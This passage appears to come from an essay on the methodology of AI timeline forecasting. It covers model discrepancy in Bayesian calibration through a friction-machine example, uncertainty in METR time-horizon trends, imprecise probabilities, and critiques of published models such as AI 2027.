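Here δ is an unknown function of the conditions *x* that represents everything the model leaves out. Analysts commonly give it a Gaussian process prior centred on zero, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves.

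Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested this approach on an imaginary machine whose true behavior they knew. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the details. The machine turns effort *x* into work. In the model, the work is β*x*, where β is the machine's efficiency at very low effort. The true β is 0.65, but the machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*). At an effort of 4, it loses a sixth of the work.

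Without a discrepancy term, 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 gave an estimate for β of 0.562, with a standard error of 0.029. With 91 measurements, the estimate was 0.571 and the standard error 0.012, so the true value was more than six standard errors from the estimate. With unlimited data, the analyst would be certain that β is 0.565.

Adding the discrepancy term δ made the range for β much wider, and more data no longer produced false certainty. But the range still missed the true value. According to *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), the estimates of β were 0.535 with 31 measurements and 0.533 with 61. The data cannot separate β from δ, because for any β there is some δ that makes the combination match reality perfectly. Predictions at effort levels within those measured were still good and improved with more data. More data did not help the prediction at an effort of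 6, which was beyond the measurements.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then used what an engineer would know about friction. They required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638, close to the truth. The improvement came from the prior, because the measurements were no better than before.

Knowing the correct β is not enough for extrapolation. At an effort of 6, the real machine does 3.0 units of work. The best-fitting straight line predicts 3.4, while a line with the true β does worse and predicts 3.9. A good prediction also requires knowing how friction grows beyond the measured range, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

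Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, report more success with a newer method, which accurately predicted how mirrors used in chipmaking behave at temperatures far above those in the data. But the analyst must still fix the average discrepancy over parts of the measured range in advance, with zero as the default. *Physical Parameter Calibration*, which sets out the underlying approach, shows how much can depend on that choice. Its example estimates gravitational acceleration, whose true value there is 10, using a model of a falling ball that ignores air resistance. Assuming an average discrepancy of zero over the whole fall gives 7.8, and over only the first half gives 8.9. To get 10, the analyst must set the average to 0.374, which nobody would know without already knowing the answer.

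In a timeline, the discrepancy is the gap between the actual time horizon and the trend. A forecaster can estimate its size from past residuals, the distances between the measured horizons and the fitted line, but how it will behave later is a matter of prior belief. Suppose the standard deviation of the gap one year ahead is half a doubling. The table shows three ways the gap might develop from there.

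| Behaviour of the discrepancy | Standard deviation after five years | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons fluctuate around a fixed trend | 0.5 doublings | 2 months |
| Each year's deviation adds to the last | 1.1 doublings | 5 months |
| The pace of growth itself drifts | 3.7 doublings | 16 months |

METR's record is too short to distinguish these reliably. Forecasters also lack an equivalent of the engineer's knowledge of friction. A shortage of good training data would slow the growth of horizons, while help from AI in research would speed it up, so forecasters cannot be sure of the sign of the discrepancy.

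### Ranges of probabilities

Some critics think a forecaster should not give a single probability when the forecast depends mostly on a number nobody has measured. Suppose a forecaster puts the middle of the prior at 14 doublings but has no reason to prefer 14 to 10 or 18. On this view, the forecast should include all three. Philosophers call this imprecise probability, because it represents belief by a set of probability distributions instead of one.

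Applied to the 14-doubling illustration, with the same spread around each middle value, it gives the following.

| Middle of the prior | Median wait | Chance within three years | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings | 43 months | 35% | 83% |
| 14 doublings | 60 months | 9% | 50% |
| 18 doublings | 77 months | 1% | 17% |

The imprecise forecast is that the chance of arrival within five years is between 17% and 83%. An ordinary forecast still gives one exact probability for each year, even if its range of dates is very wide.

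The best argument for imprecision is that people acquire reliable intuitions through feedback. Weather forecasters learn what "70%" feels like because they find out the next day whether it rained. Nobody has had that kind of feedback about the horizon that full automation of coding requires, so a forecaster's feeling that 14 is better than 10 may carry no information. Supporters of precise forecasts reply that skilled forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. That record supports putting numbers on unfamiliar events, but it doesn't show how precise the numbers can be for an event this unusual and this far ahead.

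Making decisions with a range is harder than with a single probability. A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 3 if the milestone arrives within five years is worth taking if the chance of arrival is above one third. A range from 17% to 83% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the decision-maker needs another rule. Preparing for the worst case means acting as if the chance were 83%. Averaging the range brings back the single probability it was meant to replace. The ends of the range are also arbitrary, since someone with no reason to prefer 14 to 10 may have no reason to exclude 9.

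For other decisions, the range is enough. If a precaution is worth taking at any chance above 10%, every probability in the range justifies it, and if it is worth taking only above 90%, none does. In either case, readers can decide without first settling the required level. A forecaster can give readers this benefit and still state precise probabilities by publishing one distribution for each serious rival prior, as in the table.

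### Whether a precise model misleads

Other critics object less to the probabilities than to the effect of publishing them with code, equations and percentiles. Most readers cannot check a simulation, and many will assume that such a detailed forecast is based on measurements. The headline date is then repeated without its caveats, as when newspapers mistook AI 2027's most likely year for its median. These critics want forecasts to open with the assumptions that largely determine the date and with tests of what happens when those assumptions change.

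Modellers have reasons not to volunteer such tests. Saltelli and colleagues observe that carrying every uncertainty through a model can give an "inconveniently wide" result, which may tempt modellers to adjust the input ranges until the output looks more useful. A reader who sees only the final range cannot tell whether this has happened.

The main reply, which the AI 2027 forecasters gave to titotal, is that decisions rest on some forecast whether or not anyone calculates it. Critics such as titotal prefer plans that would hold up whether AI arrives early or late, but such plans may not exist or may be poor. Someone who expects full automation within three years might join the current government immediately, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise between the two could work badly in either case.

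People who must forecast will make guesses whether or not they publish a model. Someone who says "probably around 2035" from intuition is also assuming a required level and a pace of growth, but nobody else can examine those assumptions. A published model lets outsiders find mistakes and substitute their own numbers. titotal could test the AI 2027 model only because its code was public, and the forecasters then corrected several errors.

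This is a strong argument for publishing models, but it mainly concerns readers with the time and skill to test them, and it does not answer the worry about everyone else. Those readers can recognize an intuitive guess as a guess, but may not see that a median from thousands of simulated runs can be one too. The two sides could still agree on much in practice, because the case for open models does not require a single date as the headline. The forecaster could give the dates under rival priors in the same sentence as the median, and name the one or two inputs that account for most of the difference.

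### Equations need as much work as parameters

Online versions of these models usually let readers adjust the inputs with sliders but not change the equations. This encourages argument about the inputs, although the equations can also move the date. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model, its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, in significant part because the new model predicted less help from AI in research before that point. Some of that reduction came from correcting how the equations treated diminishing returns. Better parameter estimates cannot make up for this kind of error. In the example of the machine with friction, even unlimited measurements led to the wrong β.

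Some structural assumptions are hard to notice because they have no parameter, so no sensitivity test on a model's existing inputs would reveal them. Most timeline models, for example, calculate how long development would take without interruption, but a war, a financial crisis or a political decision to pause could interrupt it. If the chance of such an interruption is 3% a year, the chance of at least one within five years is about one in seven.

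Forecasters could look for such omissions by asking people who disagree with them to write down a different set of equations, not just different values for the same ones. Running several sets side by side would show how much the forecast date depends on which one is used. Combining them into one forecast would again require weights that depend mostly on priors, as with Moss's growth curves.
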